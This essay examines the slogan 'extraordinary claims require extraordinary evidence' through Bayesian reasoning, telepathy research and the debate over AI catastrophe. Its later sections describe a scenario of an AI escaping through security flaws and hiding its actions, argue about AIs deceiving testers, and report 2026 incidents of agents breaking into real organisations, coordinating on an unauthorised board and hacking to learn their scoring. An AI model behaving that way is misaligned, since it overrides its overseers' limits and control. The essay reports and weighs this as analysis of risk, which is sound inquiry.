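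High stakes are a reason to check a claim carefully, as Sagan wanted with stories of alien abduction, but they do not make the claim improbable. Arbital's *Extraordinary claims* asks readers to imagine judging, before anyone had looked at temperature records, whether adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere would warm the earth. The consequences would be enormous and the remedies expensive, but neither affects how the gas absorbs heat. Since carbon dioxide was known to trap heat, warming was the ordinary expectation, and a prediction of no warming would have required a further assumption, such as plants absorbing the extra gas. The distinction between high stakes and improbability also matters when people call AI catastrophe an extraordinary claim.

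Finally, a claim may simply surprise the person who hears it. In *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence? A discussion* (2021), the psychologist Richard Shiffrin says he was sceptical when he read that honeybees could do arithmetic, because mathematics is hard enough to teach in schools. In the experiments, bees learned to choose a pattern with one more or one fewer shape than the last, depending on the shapes' colour, and then applied the rule to a number they had not met in training. Marco Zorzi, who had studied how number skills can emerge in almost randomly wired networks, found the result interesting but not extraordinary. Shiffrin accepts that his reaction may have reflected his lack of expertise. A surprised listener can often learn more by asking a specialist than by demanding a better experiment.

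Improbability is the only one of the five meanings that determines how strong the evidence has to be. The others matter when they make a claim improbable, as contradicting a well-tested law usually does.

### Deming's own definition

Deming proposes a narrower meaning, which he finds in Hume. A claim is extraordinary only if a massive number of observations directly contradict it, and extraordinary evidence is a still larger number of observations that support it. If people have seen lead fall a million times, he says, they need a million and one observations to establish that it will stay suspended in the air.

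This would prevent many misuses of the slogan, but it repeats the mistake in Hume's rule of subtraction. If a hundred thousand competent people had separately watched lead hang in the air, physicists would conclude that it sometimes does so and try to find out when, without waiting for another nine hundred thousand reports.

Deming also requires the earlier observations to match the new case in every respect. If even one condition has changed, he says, earlier failures no longer count, so a first success at cold fusion would leave the evidence at "one-to-zero" in its favour. By that reasoning a perpetual-motion machine of a new design would not be extraordinary, since nobody has watched that design fail, yet the evidence for the conservation of energy covers machines that nobody has built. Deming, like Hume in the case of the Indian prince, faces the problem of deciding which differences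 in circumstances matter.

His reading of Hume is also doubtful, because Hume called frost "extraordinary" for people in a hot country but denied in the same discussion that it contradicted their experience.

### Three meanings of "extraordinary evidence"

The simplest meaning of "extraordinary evidence" is strong evidence. LessWrong, a website about reasoning, defines the term as evidence that makes a highly unlikely event likely. Under this definition the slogan is true but nearly empty, because it means only that an improbable claim needs enough evidence to make it probable.

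The slogan can still be a useful reminder that evidence good enough for one claim may not be good enough for another. Weinberg makes the same point as Laplace did with the white ball, using the example of an employee called Homer who gives the true reason for being late 95% of the time. If traffic causes 98% of Homer's delays and alien abductions cause 2%, he is right almost every time he blames traffic but only 28% of the time he blames aliens.

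Other people take "extraordinary" to mean unusual in kind, so that statistics or witness reports could never be enough for a strange claim. Deming rightly objects that science does not have two types of evidence. Biot, for example, used interviews and a map to establish that stones had fallen from the sky at L'Aigle. Additional evidence doesn't need to be remarkable, but it should be of a kind that would not go wrong for the same reason as the existing evidence. That explains why Earman would prefer a piece of a flying saucer to any number of abduction stories.

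"Extraordinary evidence" can also mean evidence beyond dispute. Nobody can supply this for any claim about the world, since a critic can always suggest an unknown error or a fraud. A person who demands it has in effect decided never to accept the claim. People can make the same mistake with ordinary claims. So8res (2016), in *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, warns against "motivated skepticism", in which people demand extraordinary evidence for an ordinary claim they would rather not believe.

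### How ordinary evidence adds up

Suppose a bag contains a million fair coins and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin and tosses it. A head is twice as likely if the coin has two heads, so one head is weak evidence that it does. But likelihood ratios multiply, and twenty heads in a row give a ratio of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. That is just enough to overcome the initial odds of a million to one against, leaving a 51% chance that the coin has two heads. After thirty heads, the odds are more than 1,000 to 1 in favour of a two-headed coin.

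As with Babbage's witnesses, the multiplication is valid only if the observations are independent. If the person tossing has learned to make fair coins land heads, a long run of heads may be due to his skill rather than the coin, and another twenty tosses by him will do little to show which.

A single ordinary observation can also be very strong evidence. *Strong evidence is common*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of someone who says "I can juggle". Few people can juggle, but few of those who can't would claim to, so most listeners reasonably believe the speaker.

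Sean McMahon makes a related case with Julius Caesar's last breath, which contained about 10²² molecules. The atmosphere is about 10²² times the volume of a breath, so if the molecules have since mixed evenly, each breath today contains about one of them on average. A particular breath has roughly a 37% chance of containing none, but the chance that a dozen breaths all contain none is about one in 160,000. A textbook and some arithmetic are enough to show this incredible-sounding result.

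McMahon expects the objection that his claim about Caesar is not extraordinary in the right way, and he asks in reply what the right way is. The best answer seems to be improbability. The claim was never improbable given what chemists know, and it surprises people only because they have not done the calculation. McMahon has a good reply to someone who uses the slogan against whatever sounds bizarre, since he has shown that surprising claims may need no new evidence, but he has not shown that improbable claims can do without strong evidence.

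### When a claim is evidence for itself

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2007 that an extraordinary claim is often extraordinary evidence in its own favour, because people seldom say very strange things without a reason. If a sober colleague reports a horse in the lift, the listener should take it seriously even though horses in lifts are rare, because sober colleagues almost never say this when there is no horse. Even Homer's excuse is evidence, since it raises the chance of an abduction from 2% to 28%.

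Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI who contributed to the same blog, disagreed about when the slogan is appropriate. Hanson's *A Model of Extraordinary Claims* says it is appropriate when people too easily make claims more extreme than their evidence justifies. Yudkowsky thought it appropriate when a claim has a very low prior probability. Both considerations belong in the calculation, since Yudkowsky's concerns the prior odds and Hanson's the likelihood ratio. An example on Arbital shows the difference with a stranger who offers to rent out his New York apartment. He may be running a scam, so his word is weak evidence, but owning an apartment in New York is not improbable.

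In Hanson's model, a forecaster predicts the size of the next disaster from an imperfect signal. The forecaster gains from being accurate but also from the attention that a frightening forecast attracts, so a listener should reduce the estimate to correct for exaggeration. The listener should also reduce it because large disasters are rarer than small ones, which makes a signal of a large one more likely to be too high than too low.

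If disasters become rarer at a steady rate as they get bigger, as Hanson assumes, the size of the correction does not depend on how unlikely the claim is. A listener who should divide a forecast of a million deaths by ten should also divide a forecast of a billion by ten. Hanson admitted he had not shown that exaggeration for attention is the larger effect in practice. His result also applies to estimates of size and does not cover claims that are simply true or false, such as that telepathy exists.

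### Unproved or probably false

Massimo Pigliucci, the philosopher who writes Figs in Wintertime, defends the slogan. He accepts Truzzi's view that the claimant's burden of proof grows as the claim becomes more extraordinary, but thinks that agnosticism is often too cautious. Suspending judgement is the only reasonable response to a claim that the number of stars visible from Rome on a clear night is even. It would be silly, however, to suspend judgement about whether quantum mechanics makes reliable predictions. Pigliucci thinks that in many cases the evidence against paranormal claims is similarly one-sided, so people can dismiss another report of telepathy as very likely bunk until someone offers extraordinary evidence.

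He agrees with Truzzi that critics must not make up explanations. In March 2004, the crew of a Mexican military aircraft recorded strange lights near Campeche. Various experts confidently blamed meteor fragments, electrical flares, plasma or weather balloons. Robert Sheaffer of CSICOP looked into it and found that the lights were flares from oil wells. Ignoring such reports can also leave them unexplained. People learned what the lights were only because Sheaffer investigated a report that Pigliucci's rule would have let him ignore.

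Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, add that people often misapply the burden of proof or use it merely as a rhetorical tactic. Pigliucci's defence avoids these misuses if the person who says "very likely bunk" can give reasons for the low prior odds.

The psychologists who discussed the honeybees also disagreed about whether scientists should meet the standard before they publish a claim or only before others accept it, which Sagan left open. Shiffrin reads Sagan's sentence as a rule about acceptance. He would publish unlikely results leniently and tolerate many false leads to find a few important discoveries. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers replied that journals usually want strong claims, that many of the extraordinary ones will be false, and that these are very hard to remove afterwards. He cited the study linking autism to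 vaccination, which did great harm even after the journal retracted it. He suggested a special section for speculation, but Zorzi doubted that reviewers could agree on what belonged there. Both sides can accept that a paper may deserve publication even if its conclusion is probably false.

### Nineteen million to one for telepathy

The hardest test for the slogan is a strange claim with very strong statistical support, such as the claim that ganzfeld experiments demonstrate telepathy. In these experiments, a "receiver" sits in uniform red light, listens to white noise and describes what comes to mind while a "sender" elsewhere tries to transmit a randomly chosen picture or film clip. The receiver then tries to pick it out from four options. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, but the average success rate in published studies is about 31%.

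In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* (2011), Patrizio Tressoldi reviewed six ways of testing for perception beyond the senses. For each he calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results are if there is a real effect than if there is none. It was nearly 19 million for the ganzfeld method and even larger for two others, but the remaining three did not give strong evidence of an effect. Someone who started at a million to one against telepathy and took the ganzfeld figure at face value would now think it 19 to 1 in favour, though most psychologists still do not believe in telepathy.

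One possible reason is that their prior odds are much lower than a million to one against. Steven Pinker argues that extrasensory perception would overturn the laws of physics, and that people with even a slight ability to foresee the future would have bankrupted casinos and made fortunes in financial markets. He uses 10⁻²⁰ as an example of a very low prior. A Bayes factor of 19 million would raise this only to about one in five trillion.

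The physicist Brian Josephson replied to Pinker that precognitive abilities might be rare, that bookmakers limit successful gamblers, and that nobody can predict future physics from what physicists now believe. Without good reasons for the low prior, he said, the Bayesian method amounts to "I don't believe it, therefore it is not true." Pinker answered that successful sports gamblers rely on ordinary information, and that financial markets do not exclude winners. The argument from markets gives good reason to doubt precognition, though it hardly justifies a prior as low as 10⁻²⁰.

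Some critics have gone further than Pinker. *On what it is to be a skeptical inquirer* (2021) quotes the psychologists Arthur Reber and James Alcock, who did not examine the data on psychic phenomena because, they wrote, "The data are irrelevant." They compared telepathy to flying pigs and concluded that any positive result must come from error or fraud. Josephson's complaint is fair here, since their position amounts to a prior of zero.

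A better reason to discount the 19 million is that it compares telepathy with pure guessing, assuming the experiments were honestly and completely reported. The record can also show too many hits if researchers stop at a convenient moment, leave out unsuccessful sessions or don't publish failures. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that such flaws would have produced a record like this without telepathy. The record is then at most about 100 times more probable if telepathy is real than if it is not, however improbable it would be by guessing alone. Odds of a million to one against telepathy would improve only to about 10,000 to one against.

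The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, but flaws of this kind are common enough in psychology. Researchers repeated 100 published experiments and found statistically significant results in only 36% of the repetitions, compared with 97% of the originals.

Bierman, Spottiswoode and Bijl (2016), in *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis*, tried to measure the effect of such flaws. They simulated experiments of the same sizes as 78 ganzfeld studies published since 1985, which had 1,083 hits in 3,494 trials. In the simulations, researchers sometimes restarted an experiment that had begun badly, counted promising pilot trials as part of the main study, added participants when a result was nearly significant, or committed fraud. Bierman and colleagues based the frequency of these practices largely on surveys of psychologists.

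Bierman and colleagues could not reproduce the published results by assuming realistic amounts of misbehaviour and no real effect. They got a good match by assuming a true success rate of 27%, so questionable practices could account for about four of the six percentage points above chance. An earlier analysis of 102 studies had calculated a p-value, the probability of getting results at least this good by chance alone, of about 10⁻¹⁶. After allowing for questionable practices, Bierman and colleagues put it at 0.003. By a standard approximation, that corresponds to a likelihood ratio of at most about 21, which is still some evidence but far below 19 million. They also say that the remaining effect might be paranormal or might come from a practice they had not identified.

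Defenders of the experiments can fairly say that the known flaws do not explain everything. Bierman and colleagues note that parapsychologists may be more careful than other psychologists, because critics watch them closely and their journals publish unsuccessful experiments. Tressoldi found that studies rated higher in quality did not get weaker results. But this does not rule out the relevant flaws, because researchers seldom report their own questionable practices, and raters cannot see what is not reported.

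The latest defence is Tressoldi and Storm's *Stage 2 Registered Report* (2024), which analyses more than forty years of studies using a plan reviewed in advance. They report an effect size of about 0.08, which would be a success rate of about 28.5% by the conversion Bierman and colleagues use. They say the result passed four tests for publication bias. Reviewing the plan prevents the analysts from choosing a convenient method, but it cannot correct flaws in the original experiments. Bierman and colleagues had also warned that estimates of how many studies are missing become unreliable when other questionable practices have distorted the published results.

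*Inner Experience*, an article in favour of taking parapsychology seriously, repeats William James's 1896 argument that a critic can find fault with each experiment without explaining them all, just as anyone can break a single stick but not a whole bundle. The argument fails if the experiments share a flaw. Different people did the studies in different places, which makes a single trick unlikely, but researchers trained in the same habits can make the same mistakes.

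New experiments could make the argument much stronger without any unusual kind of evidence. If the true success rate is 27%, it would take about 13,000 trials on average to produce a likelihood ratio of a million against guessing, nearly four times as many as Bierman and colleagues had. The researchers would have to fix the number of trials beforehand, publish every result, and keep any remaining bias well below two percentage points, because running more trials does not reduce bias.

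## The slogan as an argument against AI catastrophe

Critics use the slogan against the prediction that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Unlike claims of telepathy, which have been tested in thousands of recorded trials, this prediction can't be checked by repeating an experiment. People who expect catastrophe usually argue that companies will build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that its goals will differ from those its makers intended, a fault known as misalignment, and that people will then be unable to stop it.

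### Andreessen, Shapiro and later critics

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who helped create the Mosaic web browser, made an early version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 6 June 2023. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He called the position of those who fear it "non-scientific" and asked what their testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was near. He complained that their main answer was "You can't prove it won't happen!"

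He made a similar case on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in *Marc Andreessen*, published on 22 June 2023. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down hundreds of Fridman's interviews into premises and conclusions. A table in the September 2026 version of their paper lists "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof" as a premise that Andreessen stated explicitly in this interview. The models worked from summaries of the transcripts, so he may not have used these exact words. In the same reconstruction, he considers it highly improbable that AI will destroy humanity, says that the arguments for this are self-contradictory and contain nothing testable, and concludes that they are unfounded speculation.

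David Shapiro, who runs a YouTube channel about AI and once belonged to the movement he criticises, used the slogan in the title of a spring 2025 essay, *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence - Why the AI Safety Doomers are Still Lost*. The essay responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which AI develops very rapidly. He wrote that "AI will probably kill everyone" is "an extraordinary claim with a dearth of evidence". He said people in AI safety "had nothing" when he pressed them for data, theory or models that supported their premises.

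Other critics have made the same demand without the slogan. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes predictions of human-level AI within a few years for a "thorough lack of any evidence" and for relying on stories and improvised models. In another thread on the forum, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, which was active in January 2026, a commenter starts from a low prior probability that such AI will arrive soon, writes that "To overcome this prior, we would need evidence", and finds almost none.

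### The argument and its target

Put together, the critics' argument is:

1. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.
2. "AI will probably kill everyone" is an extraordinary claim.
3. The evidence for it is not extraordinary.
4. People should therefore reject it.

If extraordinary evidence just means strong evidence, the opening premise is true of any improbable claim. Some critics seem to want a particular kind of evidence instead. According to a clarification added on 29 January 2026, *Beware of non evidence based argumentation* uses "evidence" in the sense of "evidence-based policy". That standard suits malaria nets, which charities can test by giving them to some villages and not to others. Nobody can run such a trial on human extinction, so a person who accepts only this kind of evidence will never accept the claim, however probable it becomes.

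The strength of the claim under attack also matters. El Louadi reads the two 2025 publications as saying that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Shapiro attacks a claim of "probably", which means a chance of more than half. Many people who worry about AI claim much less. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) discusses a one-in-ten risk, and *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* asks readers to accept only a 1% chance that, within a decade, someone will develop technology that humanity might not survive.

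These claims need very different amounts of evidence. Suppose a careful reader starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 against AI catastrophe. To think it more likely than not, the reader needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 10,000. A ratio of about 1,100 raises the probability to 10%, and a ratio of about 100 raises it to 1%. If the ratio were 200, Shapiro would be right about "probably", but the reader would still think there was a 2% chance of the end of the human race. Truzzi advised looking at the strongest evidence for the most modest version of a claim. Critics of AI catastrophe have often done the reverse, partly because the people who make the boldest predictions get the most attention.

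### No precedent

No technology has ever wiped out humanity, but no one has yet lived alongside a machine more capable than people in every respect. By Hume's rule, AI catastrophe is more like the frost the Indian prince had never experienced than like a resurrection. The lack of precedent is therefore weaker evidence against such a catastrophe, though this does not make it likely. The record of survival is also less informative than it looks, because anyone able to consult history will find that humanity has survived, whether past risks were large or small.

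Critics can reply that the circumstances are not new, because AI is one more machine and people have a long record of making machines safe. Truong and colleagues give the example of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who says in their reconstruction of his interview that engineers made jet engines safe through decades of small improvements, that human-level AI will also arrive gradually, and that people can design how it behaves. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is impossible to control, replies in effect that nobody designs a modern AI like this. He says its abilities emerge from a training process that its makers poorly understand, and a single failure could be fatal, so there might be no decades of small improvements.

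Truong and colleagues found that disagreements about extinction most often stemmed from this question of design versus emergence. Hume's discussion of the prince left open the same question of which differences in circumstances matter. If LeCun is right, the good record of earlier machines is strong evidence about AI. If Yampolskiy is right, that record resembles the prince's experience of warm rivers. The slogan can't settle this, because a person has to decide which differences matter before knowing how extraordinary the claim is.

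### Many steps

The claim may also seem extraordinary because several things have to happen for it to come true. According to El Louadi, both 2025 publications rely on a sequence of three steps: an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, then superintelligence, then lethal misalignment. The whole sequence can't be more probable than its least probable step, and a vivid story can hide this by making each step sound natural.

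How much this lowers the probability depends on how likely each step is. Someone who gives each of the three steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole chain a 73% chance. Someone who gives each step 50% should give the chain 12.5%, and someone who gives each step 10% should give it one in 1,000. Having three steps is therefore a good reason to ask what supports each of them, but it does not show that the claim is wildly improbable.

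Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe. If AI could escape human control without an intelligence explosion, for instance because companies and armies had handed over many decisions to systems of roughly human ability, the chance of catastrophe is higher than the chance of this chain. Critics who break the story into more steps should check that each one is necessary.

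### Failed prophecies

Andreessen relies more on history. He writes that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic that it would destroy society or the world. He also compares believers in killer AI to Californian cults. Many people have predicted the end of the world, and they have all been wrong so far.

This is Hume's argument from the record of religious miracles, and it has some force. If predictions of doom usually come from people who are anxious or want attention, another such prediction is weak evidence. Shapiro adds that people notice bad news more than good, and that warnings about AI have brought some people fame. He says he found it intoxicating to go viral for saying "AI might kill everyone". People who gain from such warnings resemble Laplace's witness who has bet on number 79, because they have an interest in what they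 report.

But the historical comparison is flawed, because a collection of failed warnings can't show how often warnings fail. The writer Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology, and if so, why such people are missing from the archive of false alarms that Andreessen cites. Even a complete list of warnings would contain no correct prediction of human extinction, because no one would be alive to record it. Warnings about smaller disasters would be a fairer sample, and some of those came true.

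Motives also matter only when people have to rely on someone's word. Shapiro's point is a reason to give less weight to a researcher's feeling that the danger is 50%, but not to a published experiment that other people can repeat. Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in technology, has an interest on the other side. He himself says that identifying people and attacking their motives is not enough, and that one should consider their arguments on the merits.

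Andreessen calls the idea that AI would kill people a "category error" because AI is not alive, and so has no goals and does not want to kill anyone. But a chess program is not alive either, and it still makes moves that beat its opponent. Whether an AI would do harm depends on what it does, and the danger that people like Yudkowsky describe doesn't require it to hate anyone. Jacobs notes that in the same essay Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor with infinite compassion and patience. If a program can behave patiently without being alive, it is hard to see why it could not also behave dangerously.

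### The charge that nobody can test the claim

Truong and colleagues compared Andreessen's reasoning with Yudkowsky's and found that the two men disagree on two basic points: whether the arguments for catastrophe have any testable content, and whether the account of how an AI would escape makes sense.

Yudkowsky's scenario, as the paper reconstructs it, begins with companies training AI on computers connected to the internet. An AI that can find security flaws could escape by exploiting one. It would do this rather than ask a person for help, because people are slow and might raise the alarm, and it would hide what it had done. It could then improve itself on a less closely watched group of computers until it was able to kill everyone.

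Nobody can safely test whether AI would kill everyone, but the earlier steps in the argument are ordinary factual claims. Researchers can find out whether companies isolate the computers on which they train AI, whether a system can find and use security flaws, and whether it conceals its actions. Scientists study the effects of a full-scale nuclear war in the same way, by examining fires, smoke and climate separately, and few people would call their conclusions unscientific just because no such war has happened. The last step, from an AI loose on other people's computers to the death of everyone, remains the hardest to support.

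Andreessen could make a stronger complaint than he does. Yampolskiy, again in the paper's reconstruction, argues that no test can guarantee that an AI is not deceiving its testers until it has gained power. That may be true, but someone who explains all good behaviour as deception and treats all bad behaviour as confirmation is no longer learning from the evidence. If observing bad behaviour should raise our estimate of the risk of catastrophe, not observing it should lower that estimate.

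Anyone who would raise their estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe after an AI system seriously exceeded its instructions must also lower it after a year without such an incident. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and thinks there is a 25% chance of such an incident in the coming year. If an incident would raise the estimate to 20%, a year without one must lower it to about 6.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 10%.

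The objection that AI catastrophe is untestable is also hard to reconcile with the objection that it is improbable. If nothing could count as evidence about AI catastrophe, the sensible response would be to suspend judgement, as with the claim that the number of stars visible from Rome is even. Andreessen needs reasons to call catastrophe highly improbable, and those reasons can be tested too.

### The evidence in dispute

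Shapiro says there are no signs that AI is becoming more dangerous as it improves. He thinks the evidence shows the opposite, that AI readily accepts correction and has no hidden malice. He cites the safety research that AI companies and universities keep publishing, and his own experiments, in which he found it easy to give an AI any values he wanted. He also says that two years had passed since a public call for a pause in AI development without anything bad happening. Finally, he cites chatbots' own answers, writing that if you ask Claude or ChatGPT whether it cares about human life, "It does."

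The chatbots' answers are the weakest of the four pieces of evidence. Companies train their chatbots to give considerate replies, so a chatbot would say it cares even if it couldn't be relied on to protect anyone. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. The research papers show that people are working on the problem, but they would do that even if it were very difficult. His own experiments are better evidence, but they concerned systems that a person could still supervise. By the reasoning above, the quiet years are some evidence, but not much, because people who fear superintelligence did not expect the chatbots of 2023 to destroy anything.

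He dismisses the experiments in which AI systems behaved badly as "artificially constructed". This is a fair criticism of an experiment that leaves the system no acceptable way to do its task, but it applies less well to the events of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic's models had also broken into three real organisations, because of badly configured tests.

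These incidents show that AI agents also exceed their authority outside invented scenarios. The organisations were real, and no experimenter had set out to produce the behaviour. The incidents also make the early steps of Yudkowsky's story much less fanciful, because the agents found and used real security flaws, and the isolation meant to contain them failed.

The incidents are weak evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction. METR thought that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test would be scored. That is a kind of misalignment, since nobody wanted them to do it, but it is far from seeking power over people. The agents had also been assigned hacking tasks, so they were more likely to break into something than an AI doing bookkeeping. People discovered what had happened and moved to contain it. Nothing in these events shows that an AI could defeat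 a determined human response, as it would have to do to cause extinction.

LeCun's expectation also fits what happened. If AI develops like the jet engine, there will be accidents, and engineers will learn from them. Such incidents are therefore fairly probable whether or not AI catastrophe is coming. Raising the estimate from 10% to 20%, as in the example above, assumes that an incident is a little over twice as likely when catastrophe is coming as when it is not. That ratio seems about right for one incident. Several incidents with the same cause, such as careless test conditions, would not each double the odds again.

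As of autumn 2026, there is some evidence, but critics can still say with good reason that none of it is direct evidence for the final steps. People's beliefs about those steps depend mostly on general arguments about what a much more capable agent could do, and on how far they trust such arguments when experience is missing.

### From doubt to denial

If the evidence falls short, the slogan justifies not believing that AI will probably kill everyone, but people who use it draw stronger conclusions. Andreessen, for example, says that AI "will not destroy the world" and calls its development a moral obligation. Under Truzzi's rule, he has to support these claims too.

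A denial needs more support as it becomes more confident. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thinks that AI will probably not kill everyone, and can agree with Shapiro's subtitle. Someone who puts it below one in 10,000 needs good reason to think that at least one step in the chain is extremely unlikely. LeCun's view that people can design how AI behaves would be such a reason if it were well established. Shapiro writes that there is no evidence that alignment is "impossible or even remotely difficult". Even if that were so, alignment might still be difficult for a system that nobody has built. He also calls it science fiction to predict the nature of technology that doesn't exist, but that objection applies to optimistic predictions too.

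Critics can defend a low estimate without claiming to know the future by arguing that superintelligence is a long way off. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argues this on the grounds that current language models lack abilities such as working out what they need to learn and learning it efficiently. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied, in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, that superintelligence is disproportionately likely to arrive in decades that have already seen extraordinary advances. A prior that spreads the chance evenly over the centuries would miss this. The exchange is useful because it is about a reason for the prior rather than who has the burden of proof.

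### From doubt to doing nothing

Rejecting a claim is different from ignoring a risk, and people do not wait until a disaster is probable before they act. They insure their houses while believing that the houses will not burn down. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company does not know how to make it safe. Almost nobody would accept that, even though the catastrophe is improbable.

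The comparison also assumes the one-in-ten figure. For aircraft, engineers could base such a figure on tests and many earlier flights, but for AI it is a judgement, and other informed people put it far lower. Passengers can also take an older plane, while a country that stops developing AI would give up some of the benefits Andreessen describes, and other countries might continue. These points weaken the comparison, but they don't show that the risk is negligible.

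High stakes can't entirely replace evidence. Craig argued that the promise of infinitely many happy lives could make up for weak testimony, and Laplace answered him. Someone could use the threat of extinction in the same way. If "You can't prove it won't happen" were enough, everyone would have to obey anyone who described a terrible enough disaster. The 1% in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* therefore needs its own evidence, but evidence for 1% is much easier to find than evidence for "probably", and it includes the agents' behaviour in 2026.

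How much evidence an action needs also depends on how drastic it is. If an engineer says there is a 2% chance that a dam is cracked, the town should pay for an inspection, but it would want better evidence before moving everyone out for a year. Likewise, a modest probability of AI catastrophe is enough to justify research and independent testing. A ban on superintelligence, which Axios reports Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, needs a stronger case. Military strikes on data centres, which Andreessen says some of his opponents support, would need a far stronger one. Andreessen is right to object when people use the same uncertain prediction to justify all of these, but his objection to the strikes is no reason to reject research and testing.

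A critic may still think that the cheap measures are useless. The Forum commenter, for example, says that nobody can usefully research the safety of technology that does not exist. This objection doesn't depend on the slogan, since it would apply even if the danger were certain. Part of it no longer holds after the incidents of 2026, because researchers can now study agents that have exceeded their authority on real networks and test ways to prevent this. But their results may not hold for a superintelligence, for the same reason that the prince could not learn about ice by studying warm water.

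## The slogan turned against those who expect AI to be safe

People who expect an AI catastrophe have three main replies to the slogan. The first is that their claim is not extraordinary. The second, the reversal, is that their critics are making the extraordinary claim, because it would be astonishing if people built machines more capable than themselves and stayed in control of them. The third is that a danger this large calls for precautions long before the evidence is good enough for belief. Each reply has to be judged separately, since a person can accept the third while thinking that AI will probably be safe.

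### Whether AI catastrophe is an ordinary claim

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) accepts the slogan but argues that "transformative AI in the next few decades" is a less extraordinary claim than people might think. By transformative he means that the AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. His argument is about when such AI will arrive, so a reader could agree with him and still expect it to be safe.

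The LessWrong post *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, which shares its title with So8res's essay of 2016, applies the same reply to catastrophe itself. Its author starts from five premises, which the post calls axioms:

1. AI keeps getting better and never gets worse, because discoveries stay on record and people keep investing more.
2. Greater intelligence always helps, which is why humans dominate the earth.
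3. Nobody knows how to align AI with complex human values.
4. Resources are finite, so any AI that acts in the world will compete with people for them.
5. Nobody can stop an AI that is more intelligent than people, because human decisions would have to defeat better ones.

The author finds these "pretty straightforwardly true" and concludes that AI risk is the ordinary claim.

AI has kept improving, but a commenter under the post points out that it may not improve for ever, or overtake people soon. If discoveries are never lost, discoveries about safety are never lost either. Intelligence usually helps, but a chess grandmaster who starts without a queen can still lose to a good club player. The author needs the stronger claim that an AI's intelligence would outweigh every advantage people have, including their control of its electricity supply.

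Whether anyone knows how to align AI depends on how much alignment is needed. Another commenter argues that a commercially useful AI has to do roughly what its users want, so companies already align their products well enough for present purposes. An obvious objection is that this would not be good enough for a superintelligence. The commenter replies that the objection assumes superintelligence will appear suddenly rather than in small steps, with alignment improving alongside ability. Small steps would help, but they wouldn't guarantee that alignment keeps up.

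Finite resources lead to conflict only if the AI pursues something that uses a lot of them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps in the argument for catastrophe. Her outline of that argument begins with the claim that a superhuman AI is likely to be goal-directed. The LessWrong post assumes this claim without defending it.

The premise that nobody could stop a superior AI is the least ordinary of the five. If AI will be both unaligned and unstoppable, catastrophe follows almost directly, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will already doubt this premise. Even if each premise has a 90% probability, multiplying the five gives only 59%.

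One commenter also objects to the whole approach, arguing that all rational people think their conclusions follow naturally from the evidence, so by this test nobody would ever have to call their own claim extraordinary.

The post does make one good point, that a critic who dismisses one story, such as the plot of *The Terminator*, has not dealt with the other routes to catastrophe. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, makes the same point and thinks the hardest route to dismiss is someone designing a dangerous AI on purpose. But this partly changes the subject, because an AI that a terrorist builds to do harm may obey its maker perfectly.

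### The reversal

The same LessWrong post also makes the reverse argument, calling the idea that AI will be safe "the extremist viewpoint". A commenter agrees that the optimist's position is the extraordinary one, reasoning that most people already think AI is dangerous. But that makes the position unpopular, which, as Deming complained, is different from extraordinary.

Yampolskiy gives the reversal a better basis. In the argument that Truong and colleagues reconstructed from his interview with Lex Fridman, he compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that to guarantee safety, people would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single error and keep it error-free for a hundred years or more, while it rewrote itself and dealt with people who wanted to misuse it. Mathematical checks can approach certainty but never reach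 it, and a program that modifies itself could store parts of its code outside what the checks cover.

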